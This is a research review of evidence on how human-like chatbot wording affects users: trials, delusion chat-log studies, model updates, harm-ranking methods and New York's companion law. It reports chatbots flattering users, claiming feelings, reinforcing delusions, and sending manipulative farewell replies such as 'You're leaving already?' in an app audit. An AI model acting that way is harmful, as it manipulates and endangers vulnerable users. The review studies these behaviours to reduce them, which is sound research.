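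When Fang and colleagues compared voice with text, they adjusted for the time people spent with the chatbot, but the voices had increased that time, from 4.35 minutes a day with text to 6.16 with the engaging voice. If a voice keeps people talking and the extra time makes them lonelier, the adjustment hides that harm.

People who used the chatbot for longer each day were lonelier, more dependent and less sociable at the end of the trial. Participants chose how long to talk, so loneliness may have led to the longer use. Across all nine groups, both loneliness and time with other people fell slightly over the month. The researchers point out that holidays or the season could explain these changes, because the trial had no group that went without a chatbot.

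A later analysis of the same trial comes closer to measuring the effects of individual expressions. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) report in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* that the share of participants who would talk to an AI about personal issues rose from 25.4 to 31.9 percent, while the share who would talk to a human fell from 82.1 to 76.5 percent. Participants could choose both. The shift towards AI was 11.6 percentage points after personal conversations and 9.5 after open-ended ones, with no shift after non-personal ones.

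Shi and colleagues then had models count 13 behaviours in the conversations, six by the chatbot and seven by the user. A one-standard-deviation increase in how often the chatbot validated feelings was associated with 1.98 times the odds that the user would later choose AI. The figures were 1.80 for expressing affection and 1.79 for empathy. These results don't establish that validation matters most. Twelve of the 13 behaviours predicted the shift, and users' sharing of problems did so about as strongly (1.91) as anything the chatbot did. The researchers tested each behaviour separately, so all 12 may just be signs of an emotional conversation.

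### Replika against word games

Unlike the two larger trials, *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) randomly assigned one group to do something else for the whole period. The 183 participants either chatted with Replika or played word games such as Wordle for at least 10 minutes a day over 21 days. Among the 155 who finished, the groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health or relationships. With fewer than 80 people in each group, though, the trial could reliably detect only effects of about d = 0.45 or larger.

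The researchers also tested whether anthropomorphism is the link between wanting company and being affected by a chatbot. This is a mediation analysis, which multiplies the strength of two steps:

indirect effect = (desire for company → anthropomorphism) × (anthropomorphism → social impact) = 0.54 × 0.30 = 0.16

The total effect was 0.29, so anthropomorphism accounted for a little over half of it. People who wanted company more at the start saw Replika as more human, and people who saw it as more human reported more impact on their social lives. Loneliness at the start did not predict anthropomorphism.

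This is weaker evidence of social harm than it first appears. The researchers measured "impact" by asking people whether Replika had helped or harmed their social interactions and relationships, then scoring how far the answers were from neutral in either direction. People who anthropomorphized Replika more strongly mostly said it had helped, and their answers to the separate social health questionnaire did not differ from the others'. The researchers also did not randomly assign who wanted company or who anthropomorphized, so the link may not be causal.

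In a follow-up survey four weeks after the trial, 22 percent of respondents from the Replika group had kept using the app, while 62 percent of those from the word-game group had kept playing. The low rate for Replika is somewhat reassuring about ordinary users who try a companion app at a researcher's request.

### Where the trials agree and clash

None of the three trials found a large change in the average participant's well-being. The two large trials both found that personal conversations can leave people slightly worse off. In the trial by Fang and colleagues, these conversations made people a little lonelier than open-ended ones did.

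Two studies differ on whether emotional or personal conversations make people depend on a chatbot, but both could be right because they made different comparisons and measured different outcomes. Kirk and colleagues found more reliance, such as wanting advice about a problem, after emotional conversations than after political debate. Fang and colleagues found less emotional dependence, such as feeling distressed without the chatbot, after conversations on set personal topics than when people chose their own topics.

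There is a similar tension over whether people want to keep using AI companions. People in the UK trial said they were more likely to seek AI companionship, yet most of the Replika users in the American trial stopped. Kirk and colleagues measured intentions and compared warm chatbots with cold ones, while Guingrich and Graziano measured reported behavior and compared a chatbot with Wordle. A warm chatbot may well attract people more than a cold one but less than Wordle. Later use is a better measure than intentions for judging harm, so a trial that randomizes style should record it.

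### Newer and longer studies

In a three-week trial reported in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) assigned 1,364 people in the United States to a chatbot that affirmed their views, one that stayed neutral, one that challenged them, or no chatbot. All three chatbots had the same instructions on tone, to isolate the effect of how they responded to users' views. Users of the affirming chatbot became less satisfied with their real social interactions than users of the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7), although they spent no less time with others. They also came to feel almost as well understood by the chatbot as by the people in their lives.

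Kirk and colleagues found that their steering vector made the model more sycophantic as well as warmer. Average scores on tests of sycophancy rose from 37 percent at λ = −1.5 to 89 percent at λ = +1.5. Some of the attachment they attribute to relationship-seeking may therefore come from the model's agreement with users.

UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a two-week trial in which 296 new university students either texted a fellow student, chatted with a supportive AI or wrote a one-sentence diary entry each day. Only texting a person reduced loneliness, and the chatbot did no better than the diary.

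Studies longer than a few weeks have so far not used random assignment. *Long-term Measurements* (2026), an overview of this research, lists an apparent exception, a 12-week randomized trial from 2023. This is probably the study by Skjuve and colleagues, but Guingrich and Graziano describe that study as surveys and interviews with 28 new Replika users and mention no random assignment.

*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. In the second survey, heavier users spent less time with other people in person, and those who spent less time with people had lower well-being. The researchers see this as support for the idea that using the app displaces human contact. But these measurements all come from the same survey, so people may have turned to the app because they were already seeing less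 of their friends. Nearly two thirds of the original group had also dropped out.

Folk and Dunn surveyed about 2,000 adults four times over a year in four countries, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*. Folk told 404 Media that the link between chatbot use and loneliness ran in both directions, which suggests a feedback loop. He cautioned against calling it a spiral, because other changes in people's lives could cause both.

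### Assigned use and chosen use

Participants in these trials used a chatbot because someone paid them to. In the trial by Fang and colleagues, they had to use it for at least five minutes a day and averaged 5.32, so most did little more than required. We may learn little from four weeks of short daily tasks about someone who opens ChatGPT at two in the morning because she can't sleep.

In two experiments by Shi and colleagues, participants said whether they would rather discuss an emotional experience with an AI or a stranger, and were then randomly assigned to one. They rated the AI clearly above the human only if they had chosen the AI. A model scored the AI's side of the conversations as equally empathetic whether or not people had chosen it, so the difference seems to come from how people received similar replies. The assigned conversation lasted only five minutes but still influenced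 what people wanted next. Of those who had talked to the AI, 70.1 percent would choose an AI in future, compared with 45.5 percent of those who had talked to a person.

A trial of assigned use could therefore underestimate how much enthusiasts enjoy a warm chatbot while still detecting how others acquire the habit.

### A trial that would separate the bundle

The steering vector changes humour, claimed feelings, claimed experience and self-disclosure together, so the UK trial can't show which of them makes people sad to leave. The trial also mainly compares against chatbots made colder than normal, so adding the same features to an ordinary assistant might have a smaller effect.

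A better trial would turn each of the main human-like expressions on or off separately. The examples here are invented replies to a user who has slept badly.

| Ingredient | Example when present |
|---|---|
| Humour | "Your neighbour's drum kit deserves its own postcode." |
| Claimed feeling | "It makes me sad to hear that." |
| Claimed experience | "I've had nights like that too." |
| Investment in the user | "I was hoping you'd come back and tell me." |

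Four ingredients make 16 combinations, and each ingredient appears in half of them. Self-disclosure is hard to test as a fifth, because a chatbot has to claim feelings or experiences to disclose any. Researchers could instead vary whether these claims become more personal from week to week.

Researchers could train a steering vector for each ingredient, but a vector for humour might also add warmth. A second model that edits each reply before the user sees it would give more control. Ibrahim and colleagues used one to remove affirming language from their neutral chatbot's replies. As with other rewritten replies, researchers would have to check that the edits hadn't changed anything else.

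The main obstacle is the number of participants needed. If separation distress has a standard deviation of about 30 points, the whole bundle's effect of 6 points is d = 0.2, which takes about 800 people to detect. Detecting an ingredient responsible for half of that effect would take about 3,200. If all four ingredients contributed equally, detecting each one's share would take about 12,800, and detecting interactions between them would take more.

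The trial would also need a group without a chatbot and better measures of how much people want to use one. After two weeks of required conversations, researchers could make use voluntary, keep the pay the same, and record who comes back and for how long. They could tell a random half of participants that access will continue, which would separate attachment from sadness about losing access. Before the trial, participants would say which version they prefer, as in the experiments by Shi and colleagues, so that researchers could compare people who got their choice with those who didn't. Follow-up surveys at six months should include people who have stopped using the chatbot, since any friendships they neglected may take longer to recover than the habit took to end.

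## Learning from deployed systems

Even a very large trial would probably miss the rarest harms. Suppose a chatbot's declarations of love contributed to a psychotic episode in one of every 100,000 users. A trial with 2,000 people would have about a 2 percent chance of including such a user, and the researchers would probably have excluded the people most at risk. At the same rate, 10,000 of a billion users would be affected. Records of real use can capture these cases, and they cover vulnerable people who have talked to a chatbot for months or years. But nobody randomly assigned these people to different versions of the chatbot, so it is much harder to tell what its wording caused.

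### Coding the chats of users with delusions

Chatbots often reinforced the beliefs of users with delusions, Harrison Dupré reported in *Huge Study of Chats Between Delusional Users and AI Finds Alarming Patterns* (2026). The study she covered, *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026), analysed 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported, or whose families reported, that a chatbot had harmed them psychologically. Many belonged to a support group for such users. One died by suicide while messaging the chatbot. Most of the messages for which the researchers could identify the model involved GPT-4o, which OpenAI has since replaced.

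The researchers read samples of the logs and drew up 28 codes, covering flattery, declarations of friendship or romance, delusional content, mental health and threats of harm. Gemini 3 Flash then scored every message from 0 to 10 on each relevant code, with the three preceding messages as context. A code counted as present if it scored at least 7, or at least 9 for some codes. On a test set of 560 messages, the model agreed with the human majority about as well as the human raters agreed with one another, but its accuracy varied by code. Humans confirmed 13 of the 14 messages it labelled as claims of sentience and 11 of the 12 it labelled as romantic, but only 1 of the 6 it labelled as friendly.

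On average, 21.2 percent of the chatbot's messages to a user claimed or implied that it had feelings or was conscious. The count included "I love you" but excluded everyday phrases such as "I understand what you are saying". Eighteen of the 19 users received at least five such messages. The chatbot expressed romantic interest in an average of 9.1 percent of its messages to a user, and 14 users received at least five of these. Across all the logs combined, more than a fifth of the chatbot's messages were romantic, so a few heavy users must have received most of them.

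After a user expressed romantic interest, the odds that the chatbot would do the same within three messages were 7.4 times the usual odds, and the odds that it would claim sentience were 3.9 times the usual. The second figure partly reflects how the codes were defined, since "I love you" can count as both romantic interest and a claim of sentience. Both figures also compare romantic moments with all conversations, including those about physics or work, so they would be high even if romance were just more common in some conversations than others.

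Moore and colleagues also found that conversations went on more than twice as long after a romantic message from either side. They estimated this with a regression:

log(messages remaining) = b0 + b1 × (code present) + b2 × (fraction of conversation completed)

This is weak evidence that romance keeps people talking, because the number of messages remaining depends on the conversation's total length:

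messages remaining = total length × (1 − fraction completed)

Halfway through, a 20-message conversation has 10 messages left and a 400-message one has 200. After adjusting for the fraction completed, b1 therefore mostly reflects the total length of conversations containing romantic messages. It would be large even if people became romantic only in conversations that were going to be long anyway. A better test would take conversations by the same user that had all reached, say, message 30, and compare those with a romantic message at that point to those without one.

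Long conversations cause a more general problem because they give any phrase more chances to appear. Suppose a chatbot writes "I'll miss you" in one message out of every 1,000, whatever the user is doing. A conversation with seven chatbot messages has a 0.7 percent chance of containing the phrase, and one with 700 has a 50 percent chance. If people in crisis have longer conversations, almost any phrase will look dangerous in a study that only checks whether it appeared.

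### Whether the chatbot leads or follows

Distress may also come before the human-like replies. According to HIIT's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time*, Replika users' Reddit posts contained more signs of loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts than those of comparison groups. But the researchers also interviewed 18 users of AI companions, who often said they had started using one during a period of loneliness, grief or relationship breakdown. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* describes a large longitudinal study of adolescents in which depression and anxiety predicted later dependence on AI. People in distress are also likely to write more emotionally, which may draw warmer replies from the chatbot. Human-like wording would then appear alongside distress in chat logs even if the wording did no harm.

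Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2026), in *Technological folie à deux*, suggest that users and chatbots can reinforce each other's output in a feedback loop. Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, tested this on the logs of the same 19 users. In their model, each message that endorses a delusion makes later delusional messages more likely, and this effect then fades. For each of four routes of influence, they estimate the effect's strength and its half-life, the number of turns it takes to fall by half.

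| Route | Strength | Half-life (turns) | Average influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| User to chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot to user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| User to own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot to own later messages | 1.25 | 2.52 | 1.09 |

The last column depends on strength, half-life and how often delusional messages occurred. Its scale is logarithmic, so 1.09 means roughly triple the odds of a delusional message. Users had a strong but brief influence on the chatbot, while its influence on them was weaker but lasted longer. The largest average influence was the chatbot's on itself, since it tended to keep endorsing delusions once it had endorsed one.

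When Mehta and colleagues removed the chatbot's influence on the user from their model, it fitted the data significantly worse. This supports the feedback loop but doesn't prove it. They explain that a cause must come before its effect, but that a third factor could also produce the same sequence. For instance, a manic episode could make a user write stranger messages over several hours, which would draw stranger replies. Labelling errors can also reverse the apparent order. If a user hints at a delusion too vaguely for the labelling model to detect and the chatbot then spells it out, the chatbot will appear to have introduced it.

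The study tracked delusions, so it can't show what declarations of affection do. Researchers could use the same model to test, for example, whether a chatbot saying "I love you" predicts that the user will later mention being cut off from friends.

### When a companion changes overnight

Sometimes a company changes its chatbot for everyone at once. In February 2023, Replika's maker removed erotic role-play after Italy's data protection authority raised concerns about minors. In August 2025, OpenAI introduced GPT-5, which was reportedly colder and less flattering than its predecessor. Boles (2026), in *Chatbot attachment issues*, describes how Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and his colleagues used both events to study attachment. They classified 54,861 posts written in Reddit forums about the two products in the 30 days before and after each update.

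| Forum | Negative posts before | Negative posts after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replika | 13% | 38% | +25 points |
| ChatGPT | 20% | 33% | +13 points |

Posts expressing sadness or anger about a loss also became more common, and some users wrote that their chatbot was "gone" or had become "someone else". Among posts about losing an attachment, about 20 percent on the Replika forum and 15 percent on the ChatGPT forum also contained mental health terms such as "depressed" or "can't cope", though using these terms does not mean a user had a diagnosis.

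An abrupt update works as a natural experiment because users don't choose when it happens. Their ages, friendships and reasons for using the chatbot are nearly the same the day after as the day before, so a sudden jump in distress probably comes from the update. This also largely rules out reverse causation, since a rise in users' loneliness didn't cause the update. The Replika update is a cleaner case than GPT-5, which OpenAI had advertised in advance, giving people time to worry or organize a protest.

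But a different mix of users may have posted after the update. Suppose a forum normally gets 100 posts a month, 13 of them negative. If an update upsets people who usually only read, and they add 40 negative posts, the negative share rises to 38 percent even if none of the regular posters feels worse. The distress would be real, but the percentages don't show how many users felt it. Following the same accounts before and after the update would help, as would comparing the forum with one about a chatbot that had not changed.

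Some of the anger may also have been about losing a choice. The Decoder's *New research suggests AI model updates are now significant social events* describes a small study of posts about the replacement of GPT-4o. Posts that framed the switch as forced contained more demands for rights and fair treatment, but expressions of grief and attachment appeared at similar rates (12.9 to 17.1 percent) regardless of how forced the switch seemed. This suggests that resentment at having no say doesn't fully explain the grief.

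Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *"Death" of a Chatbot*, found that how users understood the loss of a companion chatbot depended partly on how much they anthropomorphized it and how final the loss seemed. Grief is poor evidence that the chatbot's earlier wording was harmful. *Artificial Intelligence Discontinuation Effects (AI-DICE)* points out that distress may be an expected response when a company suddenly withdraws a source of support, and people grieve for friends who never harmed them. It is also unclear whether users missed the declarations of love, the flattery or the role-play.

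### Auditing goodbyes

In an audit, researchers use a product as a customer would and record what it does. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested how six companion apps responded when users tried to leave. GPT-4o played the user for four exchanges with each companion and then sent a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now". The researchers ran 200 of these conversations per app and classified the replies to the farewell.

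The researchers found emotional manipulation in 59 percent of PolyBuzz's replies, 57 percent of Talkie's, 31 percent of Replika's, 26.5 percent of Character.AI's and 13.5 percent of Chai's. The average for these five apps was 37.4 percent. They found none in replies from the sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on well-being. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon.

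The simulated users all behaved in much the same way, so their distress can't explain the differences between apps. Flourish's result shows that a companion app can operate without these replies. But each conversation was short and began with no earlier history, so the audit can't show how an app replies to someone who has used it every night for a year. The rates also apply only to farewells, which appeared in 11.5 to 23.2 percent of conversations in three other datasets. If that holds for the five apps, about 4 to 9 percent of their conversations would include a manipulative reply to a goodbye.

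To test whether the replies worked, the researchers had 1,161 people chat with an AI companion for 15 minutes and choose a farewell. Each person then received one of six replies at random and could leave or stay for up to ten more minutes.

| Reply to the farewell | Average time stayed | Messages sent |
|---|---|---|
| "Goodbye and take care" | 16 seconds | 0.23 |
| "I exist solely for you, remember?" | 42 seconds | 0.93 |
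| "You're leaving already?" | 43 seconds | 0.98 |
| "I didn't even get an answer!" | 55 seconds | 1.46 |
| "Grabs you by the arm before you can leave" | 63 seconds | 1.59 |
| "before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 98 seconds | 3.60 |

All five manipulative replies kept people in the conversation longer than the polite goodbye did. The reply that most openly claimed an emotional need had the smallest effect, and one that made people curious had the largest. Among people who kept writing after a manipulative reply, 43 percent answered politely and 75 percent repeated that they wanted to leave. Many seem to have been as polite as they would be with a person. The extra minute or so would matter more if this happened every night.

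Combining the methods is useful because the audit measures how often real products send such replies and the randomized experiment measures the effects of those replies. Audits need repeating because products change. Character.AI, for example, has since gone bankrupt, as Harrison Dupré reported in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (2026).

### Court cases and published reports

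Individual cases can reveal sequences of events that survey designers might not think to ask about. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* describes a 2026 lawsuit in which a California man with bipolar disorder alleges that he shared intense delusions with ChatGPT, and that it drove him deeper into them and encouraged him to attempt suicide. He blames a lack of safeguards. By his own account, he was already ill and having delusions, so the dispute is about whether the chatbot made them worse.

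CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* describes a mother's lawsuit against OpenAI over her daughter's death. The death is established, and CBS News reports that the daughter confided in ChatGPT that night, but the claim that the chatbot's design led to her suicide is an allegation. To judge it, a court would have to consider what she would have done if the replies had been different. Researchers can answer the same question for groups with a randomized experiment. Lawsuits can still produce good evidence, because courts can order companies to hand over complete logs and internal tests.

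The number of lawsuits is a poor measure of the number of people harmed. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, count eight complaints by state attorneys general and five by private plaintiffs in one week of October. The eight states used the same lawyers, and their complaints share long identical passages, so they are not eight independent investigations.

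News coverage is selective too. Chung and colleagues (2026) reviewed media reports of psychiatric harm linked to generative AI and found that they concentrate on severe outcomes, especially suicides among young people. Families and journalists have less reason to publicize the case of someone who slowly stopped seeing friends, or someone who heard "I love you" from a chatbot every day and was not harmed. Researchers who looked only at published cases would overestimate how often such phrases precede severe harm and would miss the milder harms.

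A headline can also make old evidence look new. In October 2026, Harrison Dupré's *The AI Chatbots That Tech Companies Are Aggressively Pushing* said that chatbots "appear to be causing serious psychological harms". The paper behind it, *Tool or Companion?* (Maurich Novelli, Shergill and Teixeira, 2026), synthesizes earlier work and presents no new data. It argues that AI amplifies existing vulnerabilities and does not directly cause mental illness. Its evidence includes the study of farewells and Mehta and colleagues' analysis of the 19 logs, so counting it as a further finding would count those studies twice.

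### Linking one phrase to one harm

The fact that 18 of the 19 users with delusions received repeated claims of sentience can't show whether such claims are dangerous. Researchers would also need to know how many similar users without delusions received them. A case-control study makes this comparison:

odds ratio = (harmed users who received the phrase / harmed users who didn't) ÷ (unharmed users who received it / unharmed users who didn't)

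If 12 of 19 comparison users had received the claims, the odds ratio would be (18/1) ÷ (12/7), or 10.5. If 18 of 19 had, the odds ratio would be 1, meaning no association. With so few people, the first result would be very uncertain, and its 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 1 to nearly 100.

When a harm is rare, case-control studies need far fewer people than studies that follow users over time. Suppose a phrase doubles the odds of a psychiatric emergency, and half of users who don't have an emergency receive the phrase. A case-control study would need about 135 users who had an emergency and 135 who didn't for an 80 percent chance of detecting the link. If one in 10,000 users normally had such an emergency, a study that followed users over time would need about 235,000 who received the phrase and as many who didn't.

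The comparison users should resemble the harmed ones in how much they use the chatbot, what they discuss and how distressed they were at the start. Researchers should also examine the same number of chatbot messages for everyone, all from before the first signs of harm. This prevents longer chats from looking more dangerous and excludes wording the chatbot used in response to the crisis. The groups could still differ in some hidden way, which researchers can check for by running the same analysis on a phrase that should be harmless, such as "Here's a summary". If that phrase also predicts emergencies, the comparison is probably unfair.

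Signs of harm have to come from outside the chat, because a user who stops writing may have recovered, switched to another app or died. Moore and colleagues had transcripts but no clinical outcomes. They cite a review of psychiatric case notes that found 38 patients whom a chatbot may have harmed, but the review didn't analyse the patients' transcripts. Linking transcripts to clinical records, with patients' consent, would fill both gaps. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* explains that risk usually builds up over days or weeks, so the records should cover more than the day of the crisis. Sleep, contact with friends and doubts about a belief may change well before a patient reaches a hospital.

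Privacy makes such data hard to share, but Mehta and colleagues' model needs only a yes-or-no label for each message, not its text. A company could label messages on its own servers and release the labels, though outsiders would still need to check some of them against the original messages.

Companies could also learn more from their own updates. If a developer already plans to remove "I'll miss you", it could remove it a month earlier for a randomly chosen half of users. Nobody would see the phrase more often than before, and any later difference between the two groups would be much easier to attribute to it.

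## Ranking expressions by harm

Even a developer with reliable measurements of every expression's harm would have to decide which one to remove first. The "most harmful" expression could be the one that does the most damage each time someone reads it, in total across all conversations, or to the worst-affected users, and these may be three different expressions.

Suppose researchers put every kind of harm on one scale, where 1 unit is as bad as losing a night's sleep, and then examine 100,000 conversations with a general-purpose system. These figures are invented.

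| | "I care about you" | "I think" |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations containing it | 2,000 (2%) | 80,000 (80%) |
| Average harm each time | 0.5 units | 0.02 units |
| Total harm | 1,000 units | 1,600 units |

"I care about you" does 25 times as much harm per exposure as "I think", but "I think" does 60 percent more harm in total because it is much more common.

Averages don't show who suffers the harm. For example, "I care about you" might appear in 2,000 conversations, 5 percent of them with vulnerable users. If it does 6.2 units of harm in each of those 100 conversations and 0.2 in each of the others, the average is 0.5, but the 100 conversations account for 620 of the 1,000 units. If "I think" does the same slight harm to everyone, "I care about you" is far worse for the worst-affected users.

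"I care about you" can also overtake "I think" in total harm. Many people would say that one person losing six nights' sleep is worse than six people losing one night each. If severe harm counts double, the total for "I care about you" becomes 380 + 2 × 620 = 1,620 units, just above the 1,600 for "I think". If severe harm has no extra weight but vulnerable users have 20 percent of the conversations containing the phrase, the average harm rises to 1.4 units and the total to 2,800. The two phrases tie when the vulnerable share is 10 percent. Vulnerable users probably have a disproportionate share of these conversations, because chatbots tend to return the affection that users express.

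All of these totals come from one formula, added up over groups of users:

total harm = sum of (exposures in the group × harm per exposure × weight)

Researchers can estimate the first two terms from experiments and usage data. The weight is a moral judgement, so they should publish the ranking under several weights. An expression that ranks first under all of them is a safer target than one that ranks first under only one.

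The total is also very sensitive to errors in small effects. If harm varies between people with a standard deviation of 1 unit, an experiment with 400 people per group has a margin of error of about 0.14 units per conversation. Multiplied by 2,000 conversations, that margin is roughly 280 units for "I care about you". For "I think", which appears in 80,000 conversations, it is about 11,000 units, seven times the estimated total. Reducing the margin for "I think" to 400 units would take about 300,000 people per group, which probably only a developer testing its own product could manage.

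### The choice of comparison

Harm per exposure is always measured against a comparison situation, which researchers have to choose. Tappin (2026), in *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?*, argues that to learn how chatbots affect people and society, researchers should compare chatbot use with whatever those people would otherwise have done.

His main example is Cheng, Lee and colleagues' research on advice about personal conflicts. In one of their experiments, the chatbot that didn't take the user's side had instructions to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Few friends would respond that way, and someone who doesn't ask a chatbot about a quarrel will probably ask a spouse or a colleague, who may be just as flattering. The experiment shows that an approving chatbot does more harm than a disapproving one, but it doesn't show whether an approving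 chatbot does more harm than a loyal friend.

Tappin also describes experiments on loneliness in which the chatbot's apparent benefit depended on what it was compared with. Talking to GPT-3 for 15 minutes reduced loneliness about as much as talking to an anonymous stranger online, while watching YouTube or sitting alone with one's thoughts did not reduce it. He notes that the researchers excluded some participants based on answers they gave after the conversation, which can bias the estimates.

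A designer choosing between two wordings can reply that none of this matters to her. Whatever users would otherwise have done, it cancels out:

(harm of A − harm of the alternative) − (harm of B − harm of the alternative) = harm of A − harm of B

Tappin concedes much of this. He writes that no comparison is "intrinsically more 'correct' than another" and that each suits a different goal. Ranking expressions by harm requires only comparing a reply that contains each expression with a plain version of the same reply.

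The reply fails if the wording changes who uses the system or for how long. Suppose a warm wording does 3 units of harm to each of 1,000 users and a plain one does 1 unit, so the plain wording seems to reduce total harm from 3,000 units to 1,000. But if 200 people find it cold and leave, the total also depends on what they do instead. If they call friends and suffer no harm, the total is 800. If they spend their evenings alone and suffer 12 units each, it is 3,200, which is more than with the warm wording. The experiment on manipulative farewells showed that wording can affect how long people stay, so a designer should at least record how many people leave and ask some of them what they do instead.

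### Subtracting the benefits

The phrases in the example may also do some good. Suppose "I care about you" gives every reader 0.3 units of comfort that the plain reply would not, and "I think" gives them 0.03 units of benefit by helping them tell opinion from fact.

| | "I care about you" | "I think" |
|---|---|---|
| Total harm | 1,000 | 1,600 |
| Total benefit | 600 | 2,400 |
| Net harm | 400 | −800 |

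"I think" does a lot of harm in total but even more good, so a developer who removed it would leave users worse off. "I care about you" ranks first by net harm.

The net figure should never appear alone, because an expression may benefit some people and harm others. In this example, "I care about you" does a net 590 units of harm to vulnerable users and a net 190 units of good to everyone else. Removing the phrase for everyone would reduce net harm by 400 units. Removing it only for vulnerable users would reduce net harm by 590, if the developer could identify them without many mistakes or intruding on their privacy. Laws that protect only minors take a similar approach, using age as a rough sign of vulnerability.

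Researchers should also measure benefits and harms over the same period. Comfort is easiest to detect at the end of a conversation, while dependence can be detected only after weeks, so a single-session study will tend to make warm phrases look better than they are. In the four-week trial with a steering vector, the boost to users' mood shrank over the month while their attachment did not. Researchers should count only the comfort that the phrase itself adds. The loneliness experiments show that a conversation with a chatbot can help, but a plainer chatbot might have helped as much.

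### What meta-analyses measure

A meta-analysis, which combines the results of many experiments, could in principle estimate the harm per exposure for each type of expression. So far, meta-analyses have mostly pooled measures of liking, trust and similar impressions.

*Effectiveness of Communication Competence in AI Conversational Agents for Health* (Qin, Nan and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing the expressions at issue here. It pools 25 experiments (4,525 participants) that compared health chatbots showing skills such as empathy, humour or small talk with versions that showed less or none. It measures effects with Hedges' g, which is Cohen's d corrected for small samples.

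| Outcome | Effect (g) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation of the chatbot, such as trust and liking | 0.45 | 0.24 to 0.66 |
| Psychological outcomes, such as stress and feeling supported | 0.49 | 0.19 to 0.78 |
| Use of the chatbot | 0.11 | −0.05 to 0.26 |
| Health outcomes, such as intending to follow advice | 0.18 | −0.13 to 0.50 |

The second row is reasonable evidence of short-term comfort. None of the four categories is a harm, but Qin and colleagues count the amount of personal information people disclose as a form of use, and unwise disclosure is one of the suspected harms. They scored undesirable outcomes, such as privacy concerns, as negative effects, but averaged them with liking and trust, so we can't tell whether a chatbot was both better liked and more dangerous.

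The analysis can't be used to rank expressions either. Qin and colleagues identified 11 strategies in the wider set of 31 experiments they reviewed. Eighteen experiments used empathetic replies, six used self-disclosure, five used small talk, and only two used emotional expressiveness. Some strategies appeared in too few experiments to compare, and several experiments combined more than one. The search also ended in December 2023, so the results provide little evidence about current systems. The effect on psychological outcomes was smaller in later studies, perhaps because the novelty was wearing off.

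Robot researchers have separated cues more carefully. Xu et al. (2023) ran two meta-analyses of single social cues in robots, one on social presence and one on trust. Neither social presence nor trust is itself a harm. *A meta-analysis of the effect of chatbot anthropomorphism on the customer journey* is larger, with 82 samples from 42 articles, but covers customers' attitudes and behaviour towards a business.

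The largest effect is the strong dislike that human-looking artificial figures can provoke. MacDorman and his co-authors pooled 247 effect sizes from 72 studies of the uncanny valley and estimated this effect at g = 1.01 (interval 0.80 to 1.22). But this finding concerns the appearance of robots and animated characters. A reader who finds a phrase creepy may also be less likely to rely on the system, so ranking expressions by discomfort could put some of the safest ones at the top.

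### Publication bias and false positives

Journals are more likely to publish studies that find an effect, so a meta-analysis of published work can exaggerate the effect's size. A common check, Egger's test, measures whether small studies report larger effects than big ones, as they would if small studies were published only when they found large effects. Qin and colleagues found no significant sign of this pattern. But for psychological outcomes, the test used only 11 studies and came close to significance (p = 0.06), so some publication bias is quite possible. Qin and colleagues also rated 11 of the 25 experiments as having a high risk of bias and only one as having a low risk.

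Testing many expressions creates a similar problem within a single study. If none of DeVrio and colleagues' 19 types did any harm, and a researcher ran a separate test on each, the chance of at least one significant result would be:

1 − 0.95^19 = 62%

The simplest correction for multiple testing divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by the number of tests, giving 0.0026. *Uncanny Valley in Conversation?* reports interactions between how human an agent looks and how deeply it discloses things about itself. The interaction for anthropomorphism was not significant after correction for multiple testing, and the paper reports it only as a descriptive observation.

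A strict threshold also misses real harms. Removing a harmless phrase usually does little damage, but leaving in one that makes people ill could do a lot. It seems better to use a lenient threshold to choose a shortlist, then retest the shortlist on new people.

Rankings are misleading even when every expression does some harm, because chance has probably inflated the highest estimate. Suppose all 19 types have the same true effect of 0.10 standard deviations, and each is tested in its own experiment with 400 people per group. On average, the highest estimate will be about 0.23 and the lowest about −0.03. A newspaper could then report that one type is more than twice as harmful as the average and another is slightly protective, even though all 19 are equally harmful.

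Statisticians deal with this by pulling each estimate towards the average, and pulling harder when the estimates are imprecise:

adjusted effect = average + [τ² / (τ² + s²)] × (estimate − average)

Here s is the standard error of the estimate and τ is the standard deviation of the true effects across expressions. In this example s is 0.07. If researchers assumed that τ is 0.05, they would keep only a third of each estimate's distance from the average, and the top estimate would fall from 0.23 to about 0.14. They could then report the chance that each expression is among the worst three, which would show the uncertainty that a numbered list leaves out.

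### Rules that restrict particular expressions

Regulators have not waited for a ranking. New York has gone furthest in naming expressions. The law's text, in the New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026), lists 12 "unsafe AI companion features" that operators may not offer to minors from January 1, 2027. These include:

- outputs suggesting that the system is human, alive or has human emotions
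- outputs implying a personal or professional relationship with the user
- personal opinions and emotional appeals
- flattery
- unprompted questions about the user's feelings

An operator must also check that a user is an adult before offering any of these features. The law covers general-purpose assistants because it applies to any generative AI system that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses" in ordinary language, except narrow-purpose tools and businesses' internal systems. The Business Council of New York State's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* objected that this definition, in an earlier version, covered every generative AI tool with a text or voice interface.

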